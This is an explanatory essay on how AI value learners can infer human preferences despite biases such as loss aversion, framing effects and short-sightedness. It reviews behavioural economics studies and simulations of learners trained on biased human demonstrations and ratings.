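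A loss can also be real but brief. Suppose selling the mug causes a pang worth 1, after which the former owner's reference point moves and they would pay only 4 to get the mug back. Any price above 5 would then make the sale worthwhile, but the owner asks for more than 8. A learner could look for this change by asking people some weeks after a sale whether they would reverse it at the same price. Few would want to if the pang was brief, but people also defend decisions they have already made, so their satisfaction would be only modest evidence that it was.

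It is less clear how people would revise their choices here than when they act on false beliefs. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with their students, most accepted that the group had favoured the status quo but doubted that they would do so themselves. Those who had noticed that one option was already in place said it should make little difference. This supports calling status quo bias an error, since people didn't endorse the feature that influenced them. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser thought that pointing out the bias would not correct it as easily as a slip in arithmetic, so it doesn't pass Kosoy's test of changed behaviour.

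### The dispute over size and cause

A learner that removes loss aversion needs to know how large it is. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95 per cent probability that the true value lies between 1.82 and 2.10. Earlier reviews found lower values. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) cites an estimate of 1.31 from 17 studies of financial lotteries and a basic estimate of 1.49 from 33 studies of brand choice.

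If an owner will sell the mug only above 8, dividing by the new mean of 1.955 gives an inferred value of 4.1. Tversky and Kahneman's 2.25 gives 3.6, and 1.31 gives 6.1. The narrow interval around the new mean describes the average, not the range across people. A learner that applied 1.955 to everyone would overcorrect for an experienced dealer, who may not be loss averse.

Oprea (2024) argues in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* that much apparent loss aversion is a mistake people make when a choice is hard to evaluate. In one task, people could take nothing or accept a lottery with an even chance of losing $10 or winning some larger amount. They typically required a prize 1.5 to 2 times the possible loss, the usual sign of loss aversion.

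Oprea then offered the same people a "mirror" of each lottery, which used the same description but paid the average of the two amounts for certain. With a loss of $10 and a prize of $16, the mirror pays $3. Choosing nothing instead is an error whatever a person's preferences, because the mirror carries no risk and no possible loss. Yet people again demanded prizes well above $10. The apparent loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong as in the lotteries, and 54 per cent as strong among university students who had more training and five times the stakes. Oprea concludes that such behaviour reveals little about people's taste for risk or loss and should not count when judging what is good for them. A value learner that followed this advice would discount λ.

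Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues reply in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (2025) that the experiment confused people. Three quarters of the subjects got at least one comprehension question wrong. The others mostly valued the mirrors correctly and still valued the lotteries as prospect theory predicts. On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn adds that 21 per cent of the subjects gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance, compared with about 3 per cent in earlier studies. People who answer at random tend to choose prices near the middle of a list, which can look like a bias. Oprea responds that people who made larger errors on mirrors also valued lotteries further from their average value, even among those who had made no mistakes in training.

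A larger study gives the critics some support. In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with more than 4,000 people to test ways of telling mistakes from preferences, including Oprea's method of looking for the same pattern in a riskless task. They studied reluctance to take small gambles, not loss aversion itself. This reluctance was strong in the risky tasks but much weaker in the riskless ones once people understood there was no risk. They also asked people how confident they were in their choices, but low confidence often reflected only fear of an unlucky result. A learner therefore can't identify errors just by asking people which choices they feel unsure about.

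In *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, Wakker (2025) accepts Oprea's basic finding but argues that it supports prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky based their value function on general features of perception that also apply without risk. They also wrote in 1979 that the departures from standard theory must lead to "normatively unacceptable consequences". Wakker therefore sees complexity as one cause of loss aversion, not a replacement for it. He cites his earlier work using prospect theory to remove the bias from people's choices and recover their "true tastes".

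Wakker and Oprea therefore disagree about prospect theory, but both would advise a value learner to treat λ as an error. Their evidence applies best to lotteries, where people must combine several amounts and probabilities. An owner deciding whether to sell a mug has no such calculation to do, so complexity is a weaker reason to discount the owner's price. Kahneman called the consequences unacceptable when he wrote about gambles, but called the effect genuine when he wrote about mugs.

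A helper can make many decisions without settling this dispute. If it is choosing a present for someone who doesn't own a mug, the value of 4 is right on either view. The dispute matters when helping someone means taking something away, as when a financial assistant proposes to sell a family's shares. The assistant could reasonably discount the family's reluctance if it came from misreading the odds, but it would need evidence about that family before discounting their attachment to the shares.

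### Prospect theory in chatbot training

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, or KTO, builds a version of the value function into the training of language models. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced it in *KTO: Model Alignment as Prospect Theoretic Optimization* (2024). Standard methods need people to compare pairs of answers, whereas KTO needs only a label of good or bad for each answer. Let $r$ measure how much more likely the model has become to give an answer than it was before this training, on a logarithmic scale. The method assigns the answer a value of

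$$\begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(c\,(r - z)\big) & \text{if the answer is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(c\,(z - r)\big) & \text{if the answer is bad} \end{cases}$$

and adjusts the model to increase the total. Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and $c$ sets its steepness. The reference point $z$ is an estimate of the average of $r$ over the model's own answers. The model gains by making good answers more likely than the reference point and bad ones less likely, with diminishing returns in both directions. In tests on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or outperformed a leading method that uses paired comparisons.

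That success is not evidence that labellers are loss-averse. The designer chooses both weights, $\lambda_D$ for good answers and $\lambda_U$ for bad ones, and the reference point describes the model, not anything the labellers own or expect. The original paper recommended giving good answers between 1 and 1.33 times the total weight of bad ones, the opposite of what loss aversion would suggest. KTO also doesn't correct the labels. If labellers mark an answer as bad because it proposes giving up something they own, the model learns to avoid such proposals, even if the labellers would have been happy with the change.

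A later paper by Ethayarajh and co-authors, *Humanline* (2025), addresses another part of prospect theory, the way people misjudge probabilities. It shows that some widely used training methods already include a similar distortion, because they limit how far any single answer can change the model. Adding the distortion deliberately let models trained on a fixed set of old answers perform about as well as models trained on fresh ones. Like KTO, the method was designed to improve training, and it does not estimate how far any individual's feedback departs from what they would want on reflection.

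## Framing and defaults: choices that change with the presentation

A mug's owner and its buyer choose differently because they start with different things. Wording alone can also move a reference point, making people choose differently even when they start with the same things and face the same outcomes. A *frame* is any part of how a choice is presented that doesn't change the outcomes, such as the wording, the order of the options, or which option takes effect if a person does nothing.

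### The disease problem

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine that a disease was about to kill 600 Americans. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Seventy-two per cent took the certain option. A second group read that under the certain option 400 people would die, while the gamble gave a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. The outcomes were the same, but only 22 per cent took the certain option.

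The Many Labs project repeated the experiment in 36 samples and reported in 2014 that the effect persisted at roughly half its original size. One objection is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would be better than exactly 400 deaths. David Mandel found that the effect disappeared when the question said "exactly", but Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson repeated the comparison and found the effect with and without that word.

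Prospect theory can explain the reversal with its curved value function. If the function's exponent is 0.88, saving 600 people counts as only 2.6 times as good as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. When the outcomes are worded as deaths, 600 deaths count as 1.43 times as bad as 400, rather than 1.5 times, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths seems better than 400 certain deaths.

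### Automatic enrolment

Defaults change real decisions too. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied the pension plan of a large American health care and insurance company. Employees previously had to fill in a form or make a phone call to join. From April 1998, the company enrolled new employees unless they declined, and put 3 per cent of their pay into a low-risk money market fund. They could change the rate or the fund, or leave the plan, at any time.

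The economists Jacob Goldin and Daniel Reck later analysed a sample of the company's records. In that sample, 49.1 per cent of employees joined the plan when they had to sign up, and 85.9 per cent were in it when they had to opt out. A noise-based learner that assumes a rationality parameter α of 1 would infer from the first figure that employees were almost indifferent to joining, and from the second that joining was worth 1.8 more to them than staying out. It would also infer that employees liked saving exactly 3 per cent in a money market fund, because many new employees kept that default rate and fund, though very few earlier employees had chosen the combination.

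The default's influence counts as a framing effect only if the default gives employees no useful information. Madrian and Shea found evidence that many employees took it as investment advice from the company. If so, the default changed their beliefs, and the learner should treat it as information. Goldin and Reck doubt this, because employees who had joined the company earlier did not move their own contributions to the new default rate. However, those employees may have ignored a default meant for newcomers.

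### Twenty choices between the same outcomes

Suppose one person answers 20 questions like the disease problem, 10 in each wording. They choose the certain option whenever the outcomes are given as survivors and the gamble whenever they are given as deaths.

The person chose each option ten times, so the noise-based learner infers that the certain option is worth $\ln(10/10)/\alpha = 0$ more than the gamble. It concludes that the person is indifferent and answers at random, although the wording predicts all 20 answers. The inferred preference also depends on the mix of questions, which the question writer chooses. With 15 questions about survivors and five about deaths, the learner would infer that the certain option was worth 1.1 more than the gamble, and with the opposite mix, 1.1 less.

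An agency-based learner that counts all policies equally considers $2^{20}$ ways to answer the 20 questions. If a utility function gives a point for each certain option, 59 per cent of these policies score at least the person's ten points, so the function gets only 0.8 bits of credit. A function that gives a point for each gamble also gets 0.8 bits, and an indifferent one gets none. A function that gives a point for the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other gets 20 bits, because only one policy in about a million does as well as the person. The learner will therefore attribute this spurious value to the person unless the reference to the wording adds more than 19 bits to the description. After 40 questions, the reference would have to add more than 39 bits to prevent this.

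Weighting policies by simplicity removes this advantage, as it did for the colleague who ate doughnuts on baking days, and the spurious value then scores about zero. Valuing the certain option also scores about zero, because the very short program "always take the certain option" does better than the person by that standard. The learner is left with nearly equal scores for valuing certainty, valuing the gamble and valuing a match between option and wording.

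A designer could exclude the third candidate by not letting utility depend on the wording. Kosoy's measure allows that dependence because it defines utility over what the agent observes and does, and the person observes the wording. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists AIXI's reliance on direct observations as a problem for a different reason, which is that people care about things they never observe, such as how many people have malaria. If utility depended only on how many people survive, the third candidate would be excluded and the others would score at most 0.8 bits under plain counting. The learner would then rightly conclude that the 20 answers are almost no evidence of which option the person prefers.

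An explicit-bias learner can infer more, but only by assuming more. Suppose the gamble's chance of saving everyone rises to 35 per cent, so that it saves 210 people on average. Prospect theory still predicts that people will choose the certain option in one wording and the gamble in the other. A learner that treats the curve in the value function as an error will remove it, count every life equally, and infer that the person prefers the gamble. That may be wrong, because the answers don't rule out that the person, on reflection, thinks it right to save 200 people for certain rather than accept a 65 per cent chance of saving nobody.

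### Keeping only the rankings that hold in every frame

Bernheim and Rangel proposed a more cautious rule in 2009. Under this rule, one option counts as better for a person than another only if the person's choices favour it in every admissible frame. A frame is inadmissible if the person is clearly making a mistake in it, for instance because of a false belief.

Neither version of the disease problem misinforms anyone, so both are admissible, and the rule doesn't rank the two options for the person who answered 20 questions. It can still rank other options. For example, if the same person would choose 300 certain survivors over the gamble in both wordings, a helper may assume that the certain option is better for them.

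A value learner can't apply the rule literally, because with enough choices a person will eventually pick the worse option by mistake in some frame. It could fit a separate softmax model in each frame and keep only the preferences that have the same sign in all of them. For Tversky and Kahneman's two groups, the fitted utility of the certain option is 0.94 higher than the gamble's in one wording and 1.27 lower in the other, so the learner would record no preference. Pooling equal numbers of answers from the two groups would give the gamble a slight advantage of 0.12, which matches neither group's preference.

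Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed-Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, point out two limits of the rule. Most data show each person in only one frame, so an observer can't tell whose choices would have changed under another. The rule also gives no information about the people whose choices do change, who are the ones affected by the choice of frame.

### Preferences of people whom the frame does not move

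Goldin and Reck's own method starts from people who choose against the frame. Someone who signs up for a pension when the default is to stay out would presumably also have stayed in if the company had enrolled them, and someone who opts out would not have signed up. Let $Y_0$ be the share who enrol when they have to sign up, and $Y_1$ the share who are in the plan when they have to opt out. Among people whose choice doesn't depend on the default, the share who prefer to enrol is

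$$\frac{Y_0}{Y_0 + (1 - Y_1)} = \frac{0.491}{0.491 + 0.141} \approx 0.777.$$

The denominator is the share of employees who would choose the same under either default, 63.2 per cent. The learner doesn't need to know who they are. The method needs four assumptions:

- The default doesn't change which option a person prefers.
- Whether an employee faces one default or the other has nothing to do with their preferences.
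- People who would choose the same option under both defaults really prefer it.
- Nobody does the opposite of whatever the default suggests.

The third assumption is the most doubtful for a value learner. If present-biased employees refuse to save under either default, the method treats their refusal as a preference. As Goldin and Reck acknowledge, the method can remove only the errors that the observed frames reveal. Present bias doesn't harm the method if it only makes people delay the decision and they choose well when they make it.

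The other 36.8 per cent of employees would follow either default, so their choices don't indicate whether they want to enrol. If all of them did, 85.9 per cent of employees would prefer enrolment, and if none did, 49.1 per cent would. Without the assumption that nobody would reject both defaults, the share who prefer enrolment could be anywhere from 35 to 100 per cent.

Narrowing the range means guessing how the people who follow the default differ from the rest. Goldin and Reck found that groups of employees who were less sensitive to the default tended to be keener to enrol, so 77.7 per cent is probably too high for employees as a whole. When they matched employees by pay, age, sex and race, they estimated that about 71 per cent of those who follow the default want to enrol. A model in which people follow the default when the decision matters too little to be worth the trouble gave 56 per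 cent, with a standard error of almost 5 points.

The same formula, applied to the disease problem, implies that half of the people would have given the same answer in either wording, and that 44 per cent of that half prefer the certain option. A learner could use that 44 per cent as a prior for the person who answered 20 questions. But the figure comes from people whose answers don't depend on the wording, so they differ from this person in the one respect that matters.

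Goldin and Reck suggest learning about the people whose choices depend on a frame by changing how easily it sways them. In their hypothetical example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data. Forty per cent agree if they have to opt in, and 65 per cent if they have to opt out. The company then makes the choice easier, perhaps with clearer privacy settings, and the figures become 45 and 50 per cent. The share of customers who choose consistently, making the same choice under either default, rises from 75 to 95 per cent. Of the 20 per cent who have become consistent, only a quarter want to share their data, compared with 53 per cent of those who were consistent before.

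A learner that assumed the two groups were alike would have been badly wrong about the people who had followed the default. This kind of experiment works only if making the choice easier affects how well people decide but not what they want. It also provides no information about the 5 per cent who still follow the default afterwards.

### What pension defaults do for employees

A company has to choose some default without knowing what every employee prefers. We can use Goldin and Reck's estimates to work out roughly how many of the employees who follow the default would get what they want.

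| Share of default-followers who want to enrol | Better served by automatic enrolment | Better served by having to sign up |
|---|---|---|
| 71 per cent | 26 per cent of all employees | 11 per cent |
| 56 per cent | 21 per cent | 16 per cent |

Automatic enrolment comes out ahead in both cases, but the margin shrinks from 15 points to 5. The count also doesn't include how much each employee gains or loses. Goldin and Reck find that people who are likely to leave within two years disproportionately prefer to stay out, which makes sense because they would lose the employer's contributions. A learner that knew who was likely to leave could therefore improve on a single default for everybody.

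People who are enrolled may also still save the wrong amount. The company matched half of what employees contributed, up to 6 per cent of pay, once they had worked there for a year. An employee who stayed at the default of 3 per cent therefore received only half of the available match. Econlib's *Nudge and Stuck* (2011) quotes Madrian and Shea on simulations from an earlier version of their paper, which suggested that automatic enrolment could lower total savings after only a few years because so many people stayed at the low default rate. A helper that took enrolment as the goal would count the policy as a success even if total savings fell.

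The best default also depends on why people follow it. If employees keep the default because they are putting off a decision they would make well, their later active choices are good evidence of what they want, and a learner could use those choices to set the default for new employees. If they take the default as advice, a new default will change their later choices too, and the learner will infer that employees want whatever default it set.

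### Correcting an inconsistency after seeing it

Kosoy expects people to correct errors they learn about, unless the errors are too minor to be worth the effort. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a similar claim in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022) with 110 people, mostly undergraduates.

Nielsen and Rehbeck first had participants decide whether they wanted six standard rules of rational choice to make decisions for them. One of these, transitivity, requires someone who chooses A over B and B over C to choose A over C. About 85 per cent wanted each rule. Only about 10 per cent wanted the reverse of a rule, such as choosing C over A in the same situation, so most people weren't just agreeing to whatever the experimenters offered. The participants then chose between lotteries, and those who had asked for a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. Finally, the researchers showed them each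 conflict between a rule they had chosen and their lottery choices, and let them change either, both or neither.

| Rule | Changed the lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same choice comes up again | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Ignore options you would not pick | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | 34% | 16% | 47% |
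| Dominance | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 47% | 13% | 37% |

*Share of violations. The remaining few were changed in other ways. The sixth rule is a variant of independence.*

Kosoy's claim fits the results well for the simple rules and worst for dominance, which tells people to take a lottery that offers a better chance of winning more than any given amount. This was the most popular rule, and breaking it is hard to defend as a matter of taste, yet people corrected fewer than a third of their violations. Nielsen and Rehbeck note that people made the fewest corrections for the three rules that involve mixtures of lotteries, which may be harder to follow. That would fit Kosoy's explanation of irrationality as a limit on thinking. Her exception for minor errors might also cover some of the conflicts people left uncorrected, since the prizes were at most $30. But if every uncorrected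 error counts as minor, no result could disprove the claim, so a fair test would need larger stakes.

People also changed their lottery choices to fit a reversed rule in 20 per cent of cases where they had chosen that rule and broken it, which suggests that some simply go along with a rule on the screen. In an online version with 500 people, participants changed their choices in 31 per cent of conflicts, whether the conflict was with the independence rule or its reverse. A learner should therefore not treat every revision as a reflective preference, especially if the person revised quickly and without understanding the rule.

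In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) gave 596 students hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, with the same options described in different ways. For example, one version described a lottery in two stages and another gave only the overall probabilities. When students had chosen differently in two versions, the researchers showed them both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. Among the 237 students who returned for a second session two to four weeks later, the share of possible inconsistencies that occurred fell from 22.4 per cent at the start to 8.4 per cent at the end.

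These students changed their choices in 46.0 per cent of the cases where they had been inconsistent, but in only 1.9 per cent of the cases where they had been consistent and the researchers asked anyway. So the question alone rarely led people to change their answers. But seeing two different answers side by side may have suggested that one was wrong.

The exception was a rule about what might have happened but didn't, which Benjamin and colleagues connect with reference points. Students were no more consistent about it after several rounds of reconsideration. This rule may be the closest of those tested to the disease problem, where the wording also affects choices by moving the reference point. In 1984 Kahneman and Tversky reported that people who had seen both versions of the disease problem often still wanted to answer them differently, but also wanted their answers to agree. They compared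 the effect to a perceptual illusion, which doesn't go away when people learn about it. On this evidence, many people recognise the inconsistency as an error but don't know which answer to correct.

### Doubts about an underlying preference

Some critics think there may be no true preference behind framing effects. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued in 2016 that economists who try to purify people's preferences of error assume an "inner rational agent" with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. Anyone who builds a value learner to remove framing effects and find the true utility function seems to make the same assumption.

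Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, accepts much of this criticism and adds another. In her example, someone is choosing between two flats at the same rent. One is small and tasteful with a short commute, and the other is large and tacky but close to nature. The person prefers the first after an annoying journey and the second after seeing pictures of the countryside on the estate agent's office walls. If an inner agent had a settled ranking, at least one of these choices would go against the person's better judgement. Thoma thinks this sometimes happens, but that often the person has never settled how much a shorter commute is worth compared with a walk in the woods.

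She grants, for the sake of argument, that a rational person would settle it, but it doesn't follow that there is already a precise fact about which flat is better for them. Similarly, the person who answered 20 questions may be irrational to let the wording determine their choices. They could become consistent by always taking the certain option or always taking the gamble, but their existing attitudes may not favour either.

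If so, a learner that gives a single answer has to get it from somewhere else, and Thoma argues that in practice it tends to come from the analyst's own values. Writers on nudging often presume that people really prefer the healthier snack, and methods that use prospect theory to correct risky choices impose risk neutrality. The explicit-bias learner did this when it inferred that the person preferred a gamble that would save 210 people on average.

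One reply is that purified preferences don't require an inner agent. Benjamin and colleagues explain that the philosopher Daniel Hausman treats a purified preference as an account of what matters most to a person, which that person can affirm or dispute. Their own procedure lets people do this, and it works well when someone sees the conflict and immediately recognizes which choice was a mistake. It works less well if the person just picks one to be consistent, because the procedure has then created a preference, and different wording on the final screen might have created the opposite one. A learner could test for this by having some people reconsider in terms of survivors and others in terms of deaths. If similar proportions of both groups settled on the same option, that would be evidence of a preference that the original wording had obscured.

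Another response is to infer less. Goldin and Reck note that someone who thinks inconsistent choosers have no relevant preference can stop at the 77.7 per cent and make no estimate for those choosers. Thoma recommends frameworks like Bernheim and Rangel's, which leave some options unranked but can still support a recommendation where people's interests are clear. She cites pension defaults as an example. Alternatively, she suggests that economists use an objective standard of what is good for people, such as their health, as long as they do so openly and under democratic control.

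For a value learner, leaving options unranked is different from being unsure how to rank them. An unsure learner has a reason to keep asking, because more data should settle the ranking. But if the person has no preference between the certain option and the gamble, further answers will only reflect how the questions are worded. After enough answers to one wording, the learner will become confident of a preference that its own questions produced.

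## Tests of the human models on simulated biased people

Researchers cannot check a preference inferred from a real person against the true one, because there is no record of what the person really wants. They simulate people instead. They choose a reward function, program a bias into the way the simulated person pursues it, let a learner watch, and compare the reward it infers with the one they chose. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) explain in *Human irrationality* that asking real people for their reward functions would not solve the problem, because the experimenter would have to assume which biases had affected the answers.

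Most of these simulations date from 2019 to 2022. Papers from 2026 extended the work to chatbot training and to people who are still learning what they like.

Many of the studies write a bias as a change to the Bellman equation, which gives the value $V$ of being in a state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[\,r(s,a,s') + \delta V(s')\,\big]$$

A perfectly rational person takes the action $a$ with the highest expected sum of the immediate reward $r$ and the value of the next state $s'$ multiplied by the discount factor δ. Changing one part of this calculation produces one kind of error.

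| Part changed | Resulting error |
|---|---|
| The maximum over actions | Softmax noise |
| The probabilities $P$ | Optimism, pessimism, an illusion of control |
| The reward $r$ | Loss aversion |
| The discount factor δ | Short-sightedness |
| The sum of present and future reward | Judging an experience by its best moment |

### The cost of assuming noise

Chan and colleagues tested all of these in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. The learner updated by Bayes' rule, and they scored it by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward. A learner that spread its belief evenly over the 64 candidates would score 4.2. One that had become 99.9 per cent sure of the wrong candidates would score at least 6.9, so watching a person can leave a learner worse off than not watching.

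This did happen to learners that treated a biased person as a softmax chooser. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a small reward nearby because a larger one was too far away for them to consider. The softmax learner took this as evidence that the small reward was worth nearly as much as the large one.

A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often did much better than the softmax learner. When simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, a learner that assumed they discounted the future steeply instead also beat the softmax learner. So a value learner that put the office worker's present-bias factor at 0.6 when it was really 0.75 might do better than one that ignored present bias. But assuming a bias where there is none also does harm, as the earlier example of a second worker with no present bias shows.

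### When a bias reveals more than rationality

For every kind of error except loss aversion, Chan and colleagues found some strength at which a correctly modelled biased person revealed more than a perfectly rational one. They had expected the rational person to be the easiest to learn from.

Their driving simulation shows why. A car had to merge into traffic, and its driver had one of four reward functions, each with a different weight on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four, so the learner's log loss was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 it would get by giving each reward function equal probability. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged normally. This difference in behaviour reduced the log loss to 0.690, which corresponds to giving the true reward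 function a probability of about 50 per cent instead of 25.

Softmax noise helps in a similar way. If somebody takes the better of two lunches two days in three, a learner can infer how much better it is, provided α is known. If they took it every day, the learner could infer only which lunch is better.

This result is encouraging for the explicit-bias treatment, but it describes the best strength of each bias, and at many other strengths the biased person revealed less. It also requires the learner to have the right model. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could deliberately act short-sightedly when demonstrating a task to a robot, but they did not test this on anyone.

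### Fitting the rationality parameter

A simpler way to improve the noise-based treatment is to measure how noisy a person is. In Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues' *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), simulated people first pursued four rewards that the learner knew, so only α was unknown. The learner then used the fitted α to infer an unknown reward from five more pieces of feedback. The study measured regret, the true reward that a helper loses by pursuing the inferred reward instead of the true one.

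Fitting α gave lower regret than setting it to the usual default of 1 when the simulated people were short-sighted or judged an experience by its best moment. It made no difference for optimists, who overestimated the chance of good outcomes. A learner given the true bias often did far better than one that fitted α.

The gain comes mostly from not overestimating α. Suppose a person picks an option that is worth 2 less than the alternative. If α is 0.1, a softmax learner gives this choice a probability of 45 per cent under the true reward function, so the mistake is only weak evidence against that function. If α is 5, the probability is about one in 22,000, and a single mistake nearly rules that function out. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise designers who are unsure of α to guess low.

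This caution decreases as evidence accumulates. Suppose a learner considers only two possibilities for the office worker who takes the doughnut two days in three: the doughnut is worth 1 more than the salad, or 1 less.

| Lunches observed | Probability that the doughnut is better, α = 1 | The same, α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 52% |
| 30 | 99.995% | 73% |
| 300 | nearly 100% | 99.995% |

If a consistent bias leads the person to choose doughnuts, a lower α only delays the wrong conclusion. Ghosal and colleagues used five pieces of feedback in each test, and a low α helps most when there is so little feedback.

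They also looked at what would happen with unlimited data. For extreme optimists, no reward function made the softmax model fit the behaviour well. For extremely short-sighted people, the model fitted very well, but about equally well with every reward function they tried, so the learner couldn't identify the true one. For optimists, the best α also varied more between reward functions, which makes calibrating it on a separate task less reliable.

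In a small study with seven real people, the researchers again told participants what to aim for. Fitting α helped when participants had to steer through a grid with slippery controls, and did no harm when they only compared two routes. It helped most when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. In the simulations, steering was more informative than comparisons for highly rational people, but less informative for error-prone people, because a comparison gives them fewer ways to make an uninformative choice. So a learner should probably use simpler questions when the person seems error-prone.

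### Biased raters in chatbot training

One fitted α still treats a person's best and worst judgements alike. Horter and colleagues, in their May 2026 paper, give each comparison its own:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(t - D_i)}}$$

$D_i$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that the rater's chosen answer reflects a bias. The researchers tune the threshold $t$ and the steepness $k$. With $t = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice with a 10 per cent chance of being biased gets an α of 0.98, and one with a 90 per cent chance gets 0.02. The model assesses the rater's answer, not the question, so a rater who answers the Linda problem correctly still counts in full.

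The tests used two sets of questions. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, including the sunk cost fallacy and the gambler's fallacy, and CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. For each question, the researchers paired an unbiased answer with a biased one and constructed the ratings themselves, usually marking the biased answer as preferred three times out of four. They fitted a reward function to these ratings, trained a language model on that reward, and counted how often the model gave the unbiased answer to new questions.

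| Biased ratings for each unbiased one | Unbiased answers, α fixed at 1 | Unbiased answers, α adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

*CogBias. Before this training, the model gave the unbiased answer 42.4 per cent of the time.*

The middle column shows the effect of acting on a spurious value. A quarter of the ratings favoured the unbiased answer, but the trained model gave that answer less than 2 per cent of the time. With three biased ratings to every unbiased one, a softmax learner infers that the biased answer has a reward 1.1 higher, and a model trained to maximise that reward will give the biased answer nearly every time.

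On BRU, the adjusted method reached 49.2 per cent, compared with 9 to 10 per cent with fixed values of α. It also scored 8.3 points higher than the model did before training, but the test had only 21 questions, so that difference could be due to chance.

Setting α to 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 for all comparisons did no better than setting it to 1 on either dataset. The theory predicts this because a single α only rescales the inferred reward. Using different values for different comparisons can change which answer the learner favours. With three biased ratings for every unbiased one, the learner favours the unbiased answer once the average α on unbiased ratings is more than three times the average on biased ones. With five biased ratings for every unbiased one, the average must be more than five times as high, which may be why the adjusted method did worse there.

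The method therefore depends on how well the judge recognises each bias. On CogBias, the judge picked out the more biased answer in 82 per cent of pairs, after the researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to correct cases where it consistently chose the wrong answer. Compared with ordinary training, the share of unbiased answers rose by over 80 points for the 21 biases the judge recognised more than 85 per cent of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it recognised less than 55 per cent of the time. Horter and colleagues report that the adjustment still helped more than it hurt when they added noise to the judge's scores, but they checked only the values of α and did not train new models.

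Lowering α also can't recover the preference behind a biased answer. As α approaches zero, the rating stops counting, but it never counts in favour of the other answer. If every rater gave the biased answer to some question and the judge caught them all, the learner would be left with its prior. An explicit-bias learner can correct for a bias of known size. Given how strongly the smell of doughnuts pulls the office worker, it could subtract that pull and infer that the salad is worth more. A learner that only gave less weight to the days when the worker chose doughnuts would have to rely on the days when the worker chose salad.

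Discarding a rating loses little in these datasets, because other ratings favour the unbiased answer and the researchers know that answer is right. But in ordinary chatbot ratings, someone who prefers a flattering review of their business plan might on reflection want a harsh one, or a kind one with two specific criticisms, and a low α doesn't show which. The results are good evidence that a learner can ignore errors that a judge model recognises, but weaker evidence about real raters, who may share the judge's biases.

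### Learning the bias from data

A designer could also have the learner infer how a person plans. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using a neural network that predicts what the person will do from a map and a reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the network could not learn both the planning and the reward without further assumptions.

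The researchers assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, then added one of two further assumptions. In one version, they gave the learner the rewards for 7,000 tasks, and it learned the person's planning from those and inferred the rewards for another 1,000. In the other, they gave it no rewards but assumed that the person was close to optimal. They first trained this learner's network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the estimated rewards together.

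The 12 simulated people included naive and sophisticated discounters like those in the restaurant grid, short-sighted planners, and people who were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Half also chose with softmax noise. The score was the share of the maximum reward that a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred reward.

| Learner | Average over all 12 | Naive discounter with noise |
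|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect choices | 67.0% | 52.8% |
| Assumes softmax choices | 79.7% | 77.3% |
| Learns planning from known rewards | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| Starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 86.4% | 75.8% |

Learning the bias helped on average, especially with known rewards, but the network was an imperfect planner. When the person was optimal, the learner with known rewards earned 86.9 per cent, while one that used an exact planning program earned 98.1. This loss was about as large as the gain from learning the bias. For a naive discounter without noise, the exact program earned 96.1 per cent even though it ignored the bias. Shah and colleagues suspect that their task is forgiving, because a helper that finds the best location can go there and stay. If so, the percentages understate how badly a learner may misjudge the person's other preferences.

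A further version started without the assumption that people are close to optimal. It predicted an optimal person's moves in new mazes better than the others did, getting 72.4 per cent right against their 64 per cent at most. But a helper that pursued the reward this version inferred would earn 2.6 per cent of the maximum. That figure was the same for all 12 people, which suggests that the network had learned to predict the moves without using the reward.

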